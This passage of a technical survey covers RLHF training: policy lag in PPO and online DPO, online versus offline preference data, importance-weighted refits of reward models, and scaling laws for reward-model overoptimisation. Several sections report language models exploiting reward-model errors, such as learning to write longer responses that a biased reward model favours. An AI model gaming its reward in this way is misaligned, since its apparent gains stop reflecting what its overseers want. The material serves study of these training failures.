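| 2 | 128 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 32 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 64 | 4 | 31.5 | 63 |

The schedule at $N=8$ has the same lags as InstructGPT's. At $N=64$ the policy generates summaries only four times in the whole run.

The rater compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. The 410-million-parameter supervised model, from which training started, won 25.4% of these comparisons. PPO's final win rate was highest at $N=1$ and nearly as high at $N=2$, then fell as $N$ grew.

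The researchers also measured how far each policy had moved from the supervised model, using the supervised model's perplexity on the policy's summaries as a stand-in for KL divergence. When they plotted win rate against this distance, the runs at every $N$ lay on roughly the same curve, so policies at the same distance had about the same win rate regardless of $N$. Policies trained on older summaries had lower win rates because they had moved less far from the supervised model.

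Lag therefore slowed PPO, which is a milder problem than making it worse. A likely reason, as with Hilton and colleagues' video games, is that more ratios start outside the clip range as the lag grows. If generating in large rounds saves enough time, extra updates might make up for the slower progress. Every run stopped after 256 updates, so the experiment didn't test this.

A lag of 63 updates is also a quarter of such a short run. In a run with thousands of smaller updates, the policy might change much less over 63 of them, so the results don't give a maximum lag that applies to every run.

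### Direct preference optimisation

Some training losses depend less on who wrote the responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ under the KL penalty and solves it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Every policy thus implies a set of scores, namely those for which it would be optimal. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the implied scores into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

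$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta d), \qquad d = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has made the preferred summary $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely as under the reference policy and the rejected one $e^5 \approx 148$ times less likely. Then $d = 3 + 5 = 8$ and the implied gap between the scores is 0.8. The predicted preference is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37, as for the reward model that scored two summaries 1.2 and 0.4. The gradient is

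$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta d)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Each step pushes the two probabilities apart, and the push weakens as the gap widens.

Offline DPO applies this loss to a fixed set of preference pairs, without using a reward model or generating new responses. In online DPO, the policy generates two responses to each prompt during training, a reward model scores them, and the higher-scoring one becomes $y_w$. Only the order of the scores matters, so a difference of 0.01 has the same effect as a difference of 2. The reward model always ranks a given pair the same way, so no finite gap minimises the loss for that pair. Online DPO therefore doesn't target exactly $\pi^*$, and how far the policy moves depends partly on the learning rate and how long training runs.

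### Why online DPO tolerates more lag

Noukhovitch and colleagues compared online DPO with PPO and with a version of RLOO they had modified to work better with old samples. PPO was best when training was on-policy, but PPO and RLOO both lost much of their performance as $N$ grew. At $N=4$, online DPO reached a higher win rate with less KL divergence than the others. At $N=64$, it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

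The researchers tested whether comparing two responses per prompt was enough to explain online DPO's robustness to lag. They sampled two summaries per prompt and fine-tuned the policy on only the better one. This method also performed worse as lag increased, so they suggest that online DPO is robust because it contrasts the better response with the worse one.

The form of the loss makes this plausible. A policy gradient is an average over the current policy's responses, so old responses give the wrong average unless the trainer reweights them. DPO's loss depends on which of two responses is better, and that doesn't change when the policy changes. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the pairs cover every possible response, the same policy minimizes the loss no matter which policy generated the pairs. An update on an old pair can still be of little use, for instance if the pair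 compares two kinds of summary that the policy no longer writes. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't isolate it, because the three methods also differ in other ways.

The larger policy was also more robust to lag. With a 410-million-parameter policy, the online DPO runs at $N=16$ and $N=32$ ended far from the best combination of win rate and KL divergence. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, the run at $N=64$ still ended close to it. Enlarging the reward model let the policy reach the same win rate with less KL divergence, but didn't make it more robust to lag. At $N=64$, the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate.

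### Asynchronous runs with a lag of one

Those experiments added lag deliberately, without the speed-up that normally justifies it. Noukhovitch and colleagues then ran generation and training in parallel with online DPO, training on the previous round's responses. At all three policy sizes, the asynchronous run matched the synchronous one in final win rate and KL divergence, and at 2.8 billion parameters the asynchronous run was 25% faster.

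Part of that gain came from better software. The synchronous run generated summaries with a training library, while the asynchronous run used a program built for generation. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, that program was 12 times as fast as the library. According to the paper, well-optimised synchronous systems would probably outperform its own set-up.

The chatbot experiment was a fairer comparison, because both runs used the fast program on one processor and trained on the other seven. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 10,000 human-written demonstrations. For each prompt, they sampled three responses and added the human one. GPT-4o labeled the six possible pairs, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the labels. GPT-4o also compared the finished policies' responses with human-written ones. The times in this table come from the paper's appendix.

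| Model | Win rate | Average length in tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 31.8% | 198 | – |
| Online DPO, synchronous | 57.2% | 286 | 213 |
| Online DPO, asynchronous | 57.2% | 291 | 154 |
| PPO, synchronous | 53.0% | 220 | 507 |
| PPO, asynchronous | 52.6% | 229 | 446 |

A lag of one did no measurable harm with either algorithm, which fits the near-tie between $N=1$ and $N=2$. The time saved with online DPO is less certain. The paper's main table gives 142 minutes for the asynchronous run and 230 for the synchronous one, a saving of 38%. The appendix gives 154 and 213 minutes, a saving of 28%, although these times can also produce the 38% figure, because the synchronous run took 38% longer than the asynchronous one. The reported time per training step fits the appendix, since 233 steps take about 151 minutes at 39 seconds each and about 210 minutes at 54 seconds each.

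GPT-4o served as a simulated rater, both labelling the pairs and judging the results. The online DPO policies wrote responses about 45% longer than the supervised model's, and the experiment doesn't separate better answers from any preference GPT-4o has for longer ones. This matters little when comparing synchronous and asynchronous runs, because their responses were almost the same length.

### Using idle hardware

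Generation and training rarely take exactly the same time, so one group of processors still waits for the other. If generation is slower, the trainer can reuse each mini-batch. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried one, two and three updates per mini-batch with online DPO. At 410 million and 1 billion parameters, more updates gave a higher win rate from the same number of summaries, but the policies also moved further from the supervised model to reach a given win rate. Lag alone had not had this effect on PPO.

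If training is slower than generation, the generating machines have time to produce more responses. The researchers sampled four summaries per prompt instead of two and trained only on the best and the worst. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst is 1.13 standard deviations for two samples and 2.06 for four, a 1.8-fold increase. The researchers measured an increase of about twofold. With half the learning rate and half as many updates, the policies reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as in synchronous training, again with a higher KL divergence. The extra divergence was smaller for larger models but still visible at 2.8 billion parameters.

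### A fixed dataset

At $N=64$ the policy generated summaries four times. If it had generated them only once, before the first update, the training would have been offline, and the lag would have grown until the end of the run. Tang and colleagues studied offline training using four public preference datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

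Both the online and offline runs used the IPO loss, as Calandriello and colleagues had. The offline policy trained directly on the rater's labels. The online policy trained on its own responses, labelled by a 770-million-parameter preference model that had been trained on the same rater's labels. All of the online policy's information about the rater therefore came from the same pairs, so it isn't obvious that generating new responses should help.

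Sampling online helped on all four tasks. In both kinds of run, performance rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, but the online policies generally performed better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two tasks. The offline runs even had an advantage in tuning, since the researchers pooled offline results from several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths but used one fixed setting for the online runs.

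### Data coverage and quality

An online run produces far more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this variety explains the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues saved every batch from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the batches in their original order reproduces the online run apart from small numerical differences. Training on the same responses in random order did little better than training on the original offline dataset.

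Shuffling 4,000 batches moves each one by about 1,300 steps on average. Half the batches then come from a later policy than the one being trained, so the experiment tests samples from later policies as well as older ones. Slight shuffling did no harm, but more thorough shuffling reduced performance. This is consistent with short lags doing little harm in PPO.

The original dataset might also have contained too many poor responses. The researchers tested this by having the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the rater label them. An offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the supervised model, even though the responses were very good. Pairs from two stages of online training, after 800 and 4,000 steps, didn't solve the problem either. Including a response from the supervised model in each pair worked better. The helpful pairs were close to what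 the policy could already write when training began.

Coverage remains a possible explanation in some cases. On the Chatbot Arena data, the policy trained on shuffled batches came much closer to the online one. Shuffled batches also worked about as well as online training when the researchers replaced IPO with fine-tuning on the better of two responses. As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the shortfall from shuffling shrank on two of three tasks, while the gap between online training and training on the original offline data closed more slowly. Larger policies were thus less affected by mismatched data, as in Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments.

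### Why offline training can move the policy the wrong way

A policy can predict which of two responses the rater prefers by comparing their implied scores. Offline policies predicted correctly for 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs and online policies for less than half, but the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with the quality of their responses.

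Tang and colleagues found part of the reason in how probabilities changed during offline training. The preferred responses became less likely, and the rejected ones presumably fell even further. Suppose both start at 10%, and training lowers the preferred response to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The preferred response is now five times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has improved, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared. In online training, the policy would start to generate those responses, and the preference model would evaluate them.

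The loss can fail to reflect this at all. For example, suppose a dataset compares only responses A and B, and the reference policy assigns a probability of 49.5% to each and 1% to a third response, C.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 |
| Sensible | 66% | 33% | 1% | 0.06 |
| Runaway | 2% | 1% | 97% | 4.3 |

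The last two policies have the same offline DPO loss because A is twice as likely as B under both. The loss is the same whether or not C is nonsense. A KL penalty computed on each policy's own responses would distinguish the two policies.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) made coverage central to the theory of preference training. As *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) summarises the argument, online methods limit this kind of drift because they sample from the current policy and enforce the KL penalty explicitly. This is compatible with the shuffling experiment. The loss may have many minima, some of them terrible, when coverage is missing. Even with coverage, a policy can fail to find a good minimum in a limited number of updates if most of its pairs are far from what it currently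 writes.

Other work from 2024 reached similar conclusions. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues improved PPO's implementation and found that offline DPO was worse at reaching high rewards. But in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues found that online sampling brings no clear gain when the highest-reward responses already lie within the offline data. That might explain why the gap was smaller on some of Tang and colleagues' tasks, but they didn't test it.

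### Reweighting the old pairs

If the trouble is that the pairs come from the wrong policy, importance weights are an obvious remedy. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the DPO loss for each pair by

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},\; c\right)$$

The reference policy appears in the denominators because the method assumes that this policy generated the pairs. The cap $c$ is necessary because the weight is the product of two whole-response ratios, each of which can vary enormously.

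Their argument concerns the KL penalty hidden in DPO's loss. For small gaps, the loss is approximately

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\, d + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\, d^2$$

The middle term widens the gap and the last term limits it. The gradient of the last term, averaged over pairs, points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence if the pairs come from the current policy. With pairs from the reference policy, this is true only while the two policies are close. The weights are meant to make the directions match again without generating new responses.

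This was tested on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a simulated rater. With a weak penalty, $\beta = 0.01$, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate after 30% to 40% of the training data and then got worse. The weighted version kept improving or levelled off, with a much lower KL divergence. It also did better on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred its responses to the dataset's own in 74.0% of comparisons, against 71.1% for ordinary DPO.

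The weights work largely by ending training early. If both responses in a pair have become ten times less likely, the weight is 1/100 and the pair has almost no effect. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the ratios fell during training, so fewer pairs contributed over time. Reducing their weight prevents damage but provides no information about the responses the policy would now write. The comparison included only offline methods, so the results don't show how much of the gap to online training the weights would close.

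### Refreshing the samples every few steps

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the range between offline and online training more directly. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct with DPO on prompts people had sent to ChatGPT, and copied the current weights to the machines generating responses every $s$ updates. They used a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to pick the best and worst responses to each prompt. The offline run used responses generated with the policy's starting weights, so its poor result can't come from training on other models' writing.

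AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are benchmarks in which a language model judges another model's responses against those of a fixed opponent. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for response length. Each cell gives the scores from two judges, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 / 32.0 | 21.3 / 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 53.2 / 39.4 | 38.3 / 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 / 61.1 | 59.4 / 43.0 |
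| DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 / 58.5 | 60.7 / 49.8 |
| DPO, $s=1$ (online) | 83.1 / 62.8 | 60.1 / 50.4 |
| GRPO, on-policy | 75.2 / 59.1 | 55.0 / 54.3 |

Refreshing the weights every ten updates ($s=10$) recovered most of the benefit of online training. The four scores average 42 for offline DPO, 61 at $s=10$, 62 at $s=5$ and 64 for online DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues call the semi-online and online results similar. That is fair for most of the scores, but on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, the run at $s=10$ scored more than seven points below the online run, well outside the reported confidence intervals.

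Training with the reward model was too unstable to use at $s=100$ with the researchers' settings. A pass through all the prompts took only 32 updates, so the policy would have trained for about three passes before the generating machines received new weights. The reward model also favoured long responses, and the policies learned to write them. The researchers chose the checkpoint to evaluate by a length-adjusted score, but had no independent simulated rater to measure how much of the remaining gain was real.

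These results confirm, with a more modern model, the large gap between online and offline training, and narrow down where it arises. An average lag of four or five updates lowered DPO's performance only slightly. The experiments don't show whether the same is true of policy-gradient methods, because Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on-policy. For tasks scored by accuracy, *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that every reinforcement learning algorithm it tested performed worse as the number of updates per round rose from 4 to 16.

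Fresh samples can also lead to a better final policy, apart from any effect on the speed of learning. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case with a restricted set of possible policies in which RLHF and offline DPO arrive at the same policy while online DPO arrives at a better one. The case does not show how often this happens in practice.

In experiments by Noukhovitch and colleagues and by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO still relied on a reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) tested online updates without a reward model. They did somewhat better than offline RLHF but fell well short of the paper's online method with a reward model.

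## The reward model as the policy moves away from its data

Importance ratios correct for policy lag but don't change the reward model's scores. If those scores are wrong for the responses the current policy produces, even fresh samples and exact ratios won't correct them.

### Why more labels of the same kind may not help

Ackermann and colleagues treat this as a problem of distribution shift. Write $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(r)$ for the average loss of a reward model $r$ on pairs of responses from a policy $\pi$. Training on pairs from the supervised model $\pi_0$ looks for the reward model $r_0$ with the lowest $\mathcal{L}^{\pi_0}$. Updating a later policy $\pi_i$ calls for the reward model $r_i$ with the lowest $\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}$. By definition,

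$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(r_0) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(r_i)$$

The two sides are typically equal only at the first update, when $\pi_i$ and $\pi_0$ are the same policy. Even unlimited labels on old pairs would only bring the fitted model closer to $r_0$, but the update requires $r_i$.

As an invented example, suppose the ideal summary of a post has 60 tokens. Labellers prefer a 50-token summary to a 30-token one in 88% of comparisons, and a 70-token summary to a 90-token one equally often. Suppose also that the reward model can only add a fixed amount to the score for each token. It then can't represent a preference for longer summaries below 60 tokens and shorter ones above.

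| Policy that wrote the pairs | Pairs of 30 and 50 tokens | Pairs of 70 and 90 tokens | Longer summary wins | Best-fitting gap for 20 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 99% | 1% | 87% | +1.9 |
| Current policy | 10% | 90% | 20% | −1.4 |

A million more pairs from the supervised model would leave the gap at +1.9. The reward model would keep scoring longer summaries higher, even though most of the policy's summaries are already too long.

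A reward model that could represent the peak at 60 tokens would fit both kinds of pair, so the mix wouldn't matter. Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but Ackermann and colleagues assume that no setting of a model's weights reproduces human preferences exactly. Flexible models also make errors because a small dataset from the supervised model contains very few long summaries. More labels reduce this second kind of error, so they can help in practice even if the reward model never matches human preferences exactly.

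### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated rater and treated its score as the true score. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then used them to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. At each stage they recorded the policy's true score and its KL divergence from the supervised model.

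They found that the true score depends on the square root of the divergence, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, according to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The score is zero for the supervised model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. (This $\beta$ isn't the KL penalty's coefficient.) Setting the derivative $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$ to zero gives the position and height of the peak:

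$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

The score is back at zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, which is $e$ times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence. With the invented values $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.17 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 (peak) |
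| 200 | 14.1 | 0.99 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

The first 10 units of divergence produce almost 80% of the greatest possible gain. The reward model's own score rises roughly in proportion to $d$ over the whole range, so it can't be used to tell when the peak has passed.

The researchers also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. With this method, the true score follows $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose this form using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits well, except close to the supervised model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

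Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. In the example, cutting $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 would double the peak score to 3.0 and move the peak from 55 to 403. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the rater's choices little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a large difference, but going over the same ones four times made none.

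Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't overoptimise faster. The true score peaked at almost the same divergence from the initial policy in both cases. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher score.

Part of the gap between the two scores would appear even without any shift. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise with a quarter of the true score's variance, and both follow a normal distribution. Responses that the reward model scores 1 point above average then have true scores only $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$ points above average, on average, because selecting for high scores also selects for positive noise. The true score therefore rises more slowly than the reward model's score, but it still rises. For the true score to fall, the errors must grow as the policy moves. Gao and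 colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data, and they also give length as an example.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to the win rates of policies trained directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula fitted about twice as closely as a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for response length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline in win rate.

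All these curves describe agreement with a model. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can also differ from what people want, which causes further overoptimisation that their setup can't measure.

### How much more labels can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, and their derivation also explains the square root. They assume that the true scores of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a policy within a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference policy, a standard inequality limits the gain in true score to

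$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2} \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

The limit is lowest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Even if a policy is optimized directly against the true scores, its improvement can't grow faster than the square root of its divergence.

The labels set a second limit. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and only a fraction $p$ of them is relevant to any given prompt. Labels can't help to choose among responses outside that group, and the best of $2pM$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above average. Together,

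$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Increasing the KL divergence therefore helps only until it reaches about the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this limit by about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

The researchers tested the effect of $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter rater and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the peak true score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992. $\log M$ fit almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990, so the test shows sharply diminishing returns but barely distinguishes the two forms. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger reward models.

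The experiment used best-of-$n$ sampling and reweighted sampled responses. With at most 8,192 responses per prompt, best-of-$n$ reaches a KL divergence of only about 8. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so the figure of 2.3 doesn't transfer directly to PPO. All the comparisons were also between responses from the fixed reference policy, so the slow growth describes what more such labels can achieve. Labels on a changing policy's responses might do better.

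### What the KL penalty prevents

The KL penalty prevents the worst overoptimisation by limiting how far the policy moves, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate at any given distance. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the true score depended only on the divergence that the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

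A limit on the average divergence also leaves room for serious errors on a few responses. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a million responses and the reward model mistakenly loves it. A policy that writes it 10% of the time, and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions, has a KL divergence of

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{1-10^{-6}} \approx 1.06$$

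A policy that wrote nothing else would use 13.8. Conversely, a policy can drift a long way in harmless directions, for instance by changing which phrases it uses most, and use up its allowance without affecting quality. The penalty can't distinguish harmless drift from harmful drift.

For the same reason, no single penalty strength suits the whole run. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of responses the reward model was trained on. If the reward model becomes accurate on other kinds of responses, the reference policy can reasonably move toward those too.

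### Reweighting the old pairs

Ackermann and colleagues try to make the reward model accurate near the current policy without asking for new labels. They refit it to the old pairs and multiply each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

The weight includes both ratios because both responses would have to come from the current policy. The probability of the label cancels, since labellers judge a given pair the same way whichever policy wrote it.

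In the length example, each pair of long summaries gets a weight of 0.90/0.01 = 90 and each pair of short ones 0.10/0.99 ≈ 0.10. The refitted gap is −1.4, the best one for the current policy. But the fit depends almost entirely on 1% of the pairs, so 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size of only about 120. The paper's error bound reflects this loss of precision, because it grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. If that weight rises from 1 to 10, it takes 100 times as many pairs to keep the part of the bound due to chance variation in the sample the same.

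Real responses have hundreds of tokens, so their ratios vary even more. The researchers therefore flatten the weights in two ways. In the denominator, they replace $\pi_0$'s probability of the pair with 90% of that probability plus 10% of the current policy's, which keeps every weight below 10. They also raise the weight to the power $\eta = 0.001$.

That power removes nearly all the variation in the weights, turning 90 into 1.0045 and 0.10 into 0.998. Even if both responses in a pair have become $e^{100}$ times less likely, the pair keeps a weight of $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$. In theory, exact weights and enough data give the right reward model, but the practical method stays close to an ordinary refit.

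Refitting the reward model after every update would be too slow, so the researchers do it after every 100,000 responses. Each time, they set the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy, where the new reward model should be more accurate. They also reset PPO's critic and the optimiser, because what these have learned is based on the old reward model. Refitting every 25,000 or 50,000 responses worked less well, probably because the new critic starts out inaccurate.

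For the main experiments, a supervised model generated about 278,000 pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model was the rater. The table shows how often the rater preferred the trained policy's response to the dataset's reference response. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was trained with GRPO instead of PPO.

| Task and policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
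| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The method beat ordinary PPO or GRPO in every row, by a much larger margin on summaries than on chat. Only the first row averages several random seeds. On the summarisation task, with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 62.9% with one refit and 70.4% with two.

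These gains may come mostly from moving the reference policy rather than from refitting the reward model. In a single-seed experiment on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Resetting only the critic and optimiser gave 60.0%. Moving the reference policy while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, and the full method with one refit gave 68.6%. The moved reference thus accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained. The remaining 1.1 points are less than the 2.9-point standard deviation between seeds in the first row of the table.

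Weakening the KL penalty improved PPO but didn't match the full method, so moving the reference seems to do more than weaken the penalty. Two refits reached 71.7%, so the refitted reward model may provide some benefit, but that benefit need not come from the weights. A reward model refit to the same data makes somewhat different random mistakes, and a policy that has learned to exploit the old model's mistakes may lose that advantage with the new one. The results show no steady trend across the published settings, which range from $\eta = 0.001$ to 0.03, and none of those settings is a refit with equal weights.

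A small artificial task gives better evidence for the principle. The policy chooses a point on a plane, the reward model has only four hidden units, and the researchers use the weights without flattening. Ordinary PPO stagnates as the reward model loses accuracy. With refits, the policy comes close to the optimum in three stages. The theory calls for a reward model that is clearly too simple for the task and for weights that are manageable. This task meets both conditions, but language models rarely meet the second.

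### New comparisons in rounds

The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round covers $d/k$ and contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$. The sum is

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

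With the earlier values, the score at $d = 7.4$ would rise from 1.5 with one round to 2.5 with two and 3.5 with four. Under the formula, each further round adds less than the one before, because the extra term $\beta d \log k$ grows only logarithmically. The formula also assumes that every new reward model has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and that distances from round to round add up.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 or 160 million, and a simulated rater of 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the rater labelled them. They then fitted a new reward model and trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

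After the first round, the true score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and fell below that of the supervised model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such divergences with every method the researchers used to combine the data. The largest gains came early, and the improvement levelled off after three rounds. A small gap between the reward model's score and the true score remained after four. The distributions of the two scores also differed, and in every round this difference started to grow again at high divergence. Comparing only the average scores would have missed some of this, because the highest-scoring responses, which matter most to the policy, are a small share of the total.

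Fitting each reward model to the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest, even though the newest came from the most recent policy. A sample of the same size as the newest set, but drawn from all rounds, also did slightly better than the newest alone. Part of the advantage of pooling must come from having more data, since the pooled dataset was four times as large by the fourth round. A single round's 1,000 comparisons would have been below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues observed, although their models and data were different.

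The old comparisons probably also remained relevant, because each round in these runs restarted the policy from the supervised model. Early in the round, the policy again wrote responses like those in the first dataset. A reward model has to be accurate on responses from every stage between the supervised model and the final policy, and the newest comparisons cover only some of those stages.

Continuing from the previous round's policy was less reliable than restarting. A policy that had already overoptimised seldom recovered, even with a better reward model, because its responses had lost much of their variety. Policies that started from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights improved steadily, but the worst cases still didn't recover. When training restarts, the new policy's distance doesn't add to the old one's, so the experiment doesn't directly test Gao and colleagues'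 formula.

This seems to conflict with Ackermann and colleagues, who continue from the current policy and get better results. The strength of the penalty probably explains the difference. Ackermann and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05, whereas Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001, which let the policy go far past the peak before the next round began. Continuing from the current policy is sensible if it has not degraded.

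Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the scores or the weights of the reward models from all rounds, and taking the lowest score that any of them gave. With the smaller reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using only the latest one. With the 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both did almost as well as pooling the data. Scoring each response with several models takes more computation during policy training, so the choice is partly between slower reward model training and slower policy updates.

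### Collecting choices while the policy trains

Rounds can be as short as one batch. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from Google DeepMind, compares four ways of collecting choices for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The choices come from a simulated rater, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. It samples them from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picks the response with the lower score, just as human labellers are sometimes inconsistent.

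| Collection | Policy that writes the pairs | Reward model | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | Supervised model throughout | Fitted once to all choices | Afterwards |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 choices | Fitted anew to all choices so far | From the supervised model each time |
| Continuous | Current policy, updated every 64 choices | Adjusted after each batch | Adjusted after each batch |
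| Uncertainty-guided | As in continuous collection | As in continuous collection, plus an estimate of its uncertainty | As in continuous collection |

Periodic collection worked best for Wolf and colleagues, using pooled data and models trained from scratch. Its drawback is having to train two new models each time. Continuous collection avoids this by adjusting the existing models, but they may retain old mistakes.

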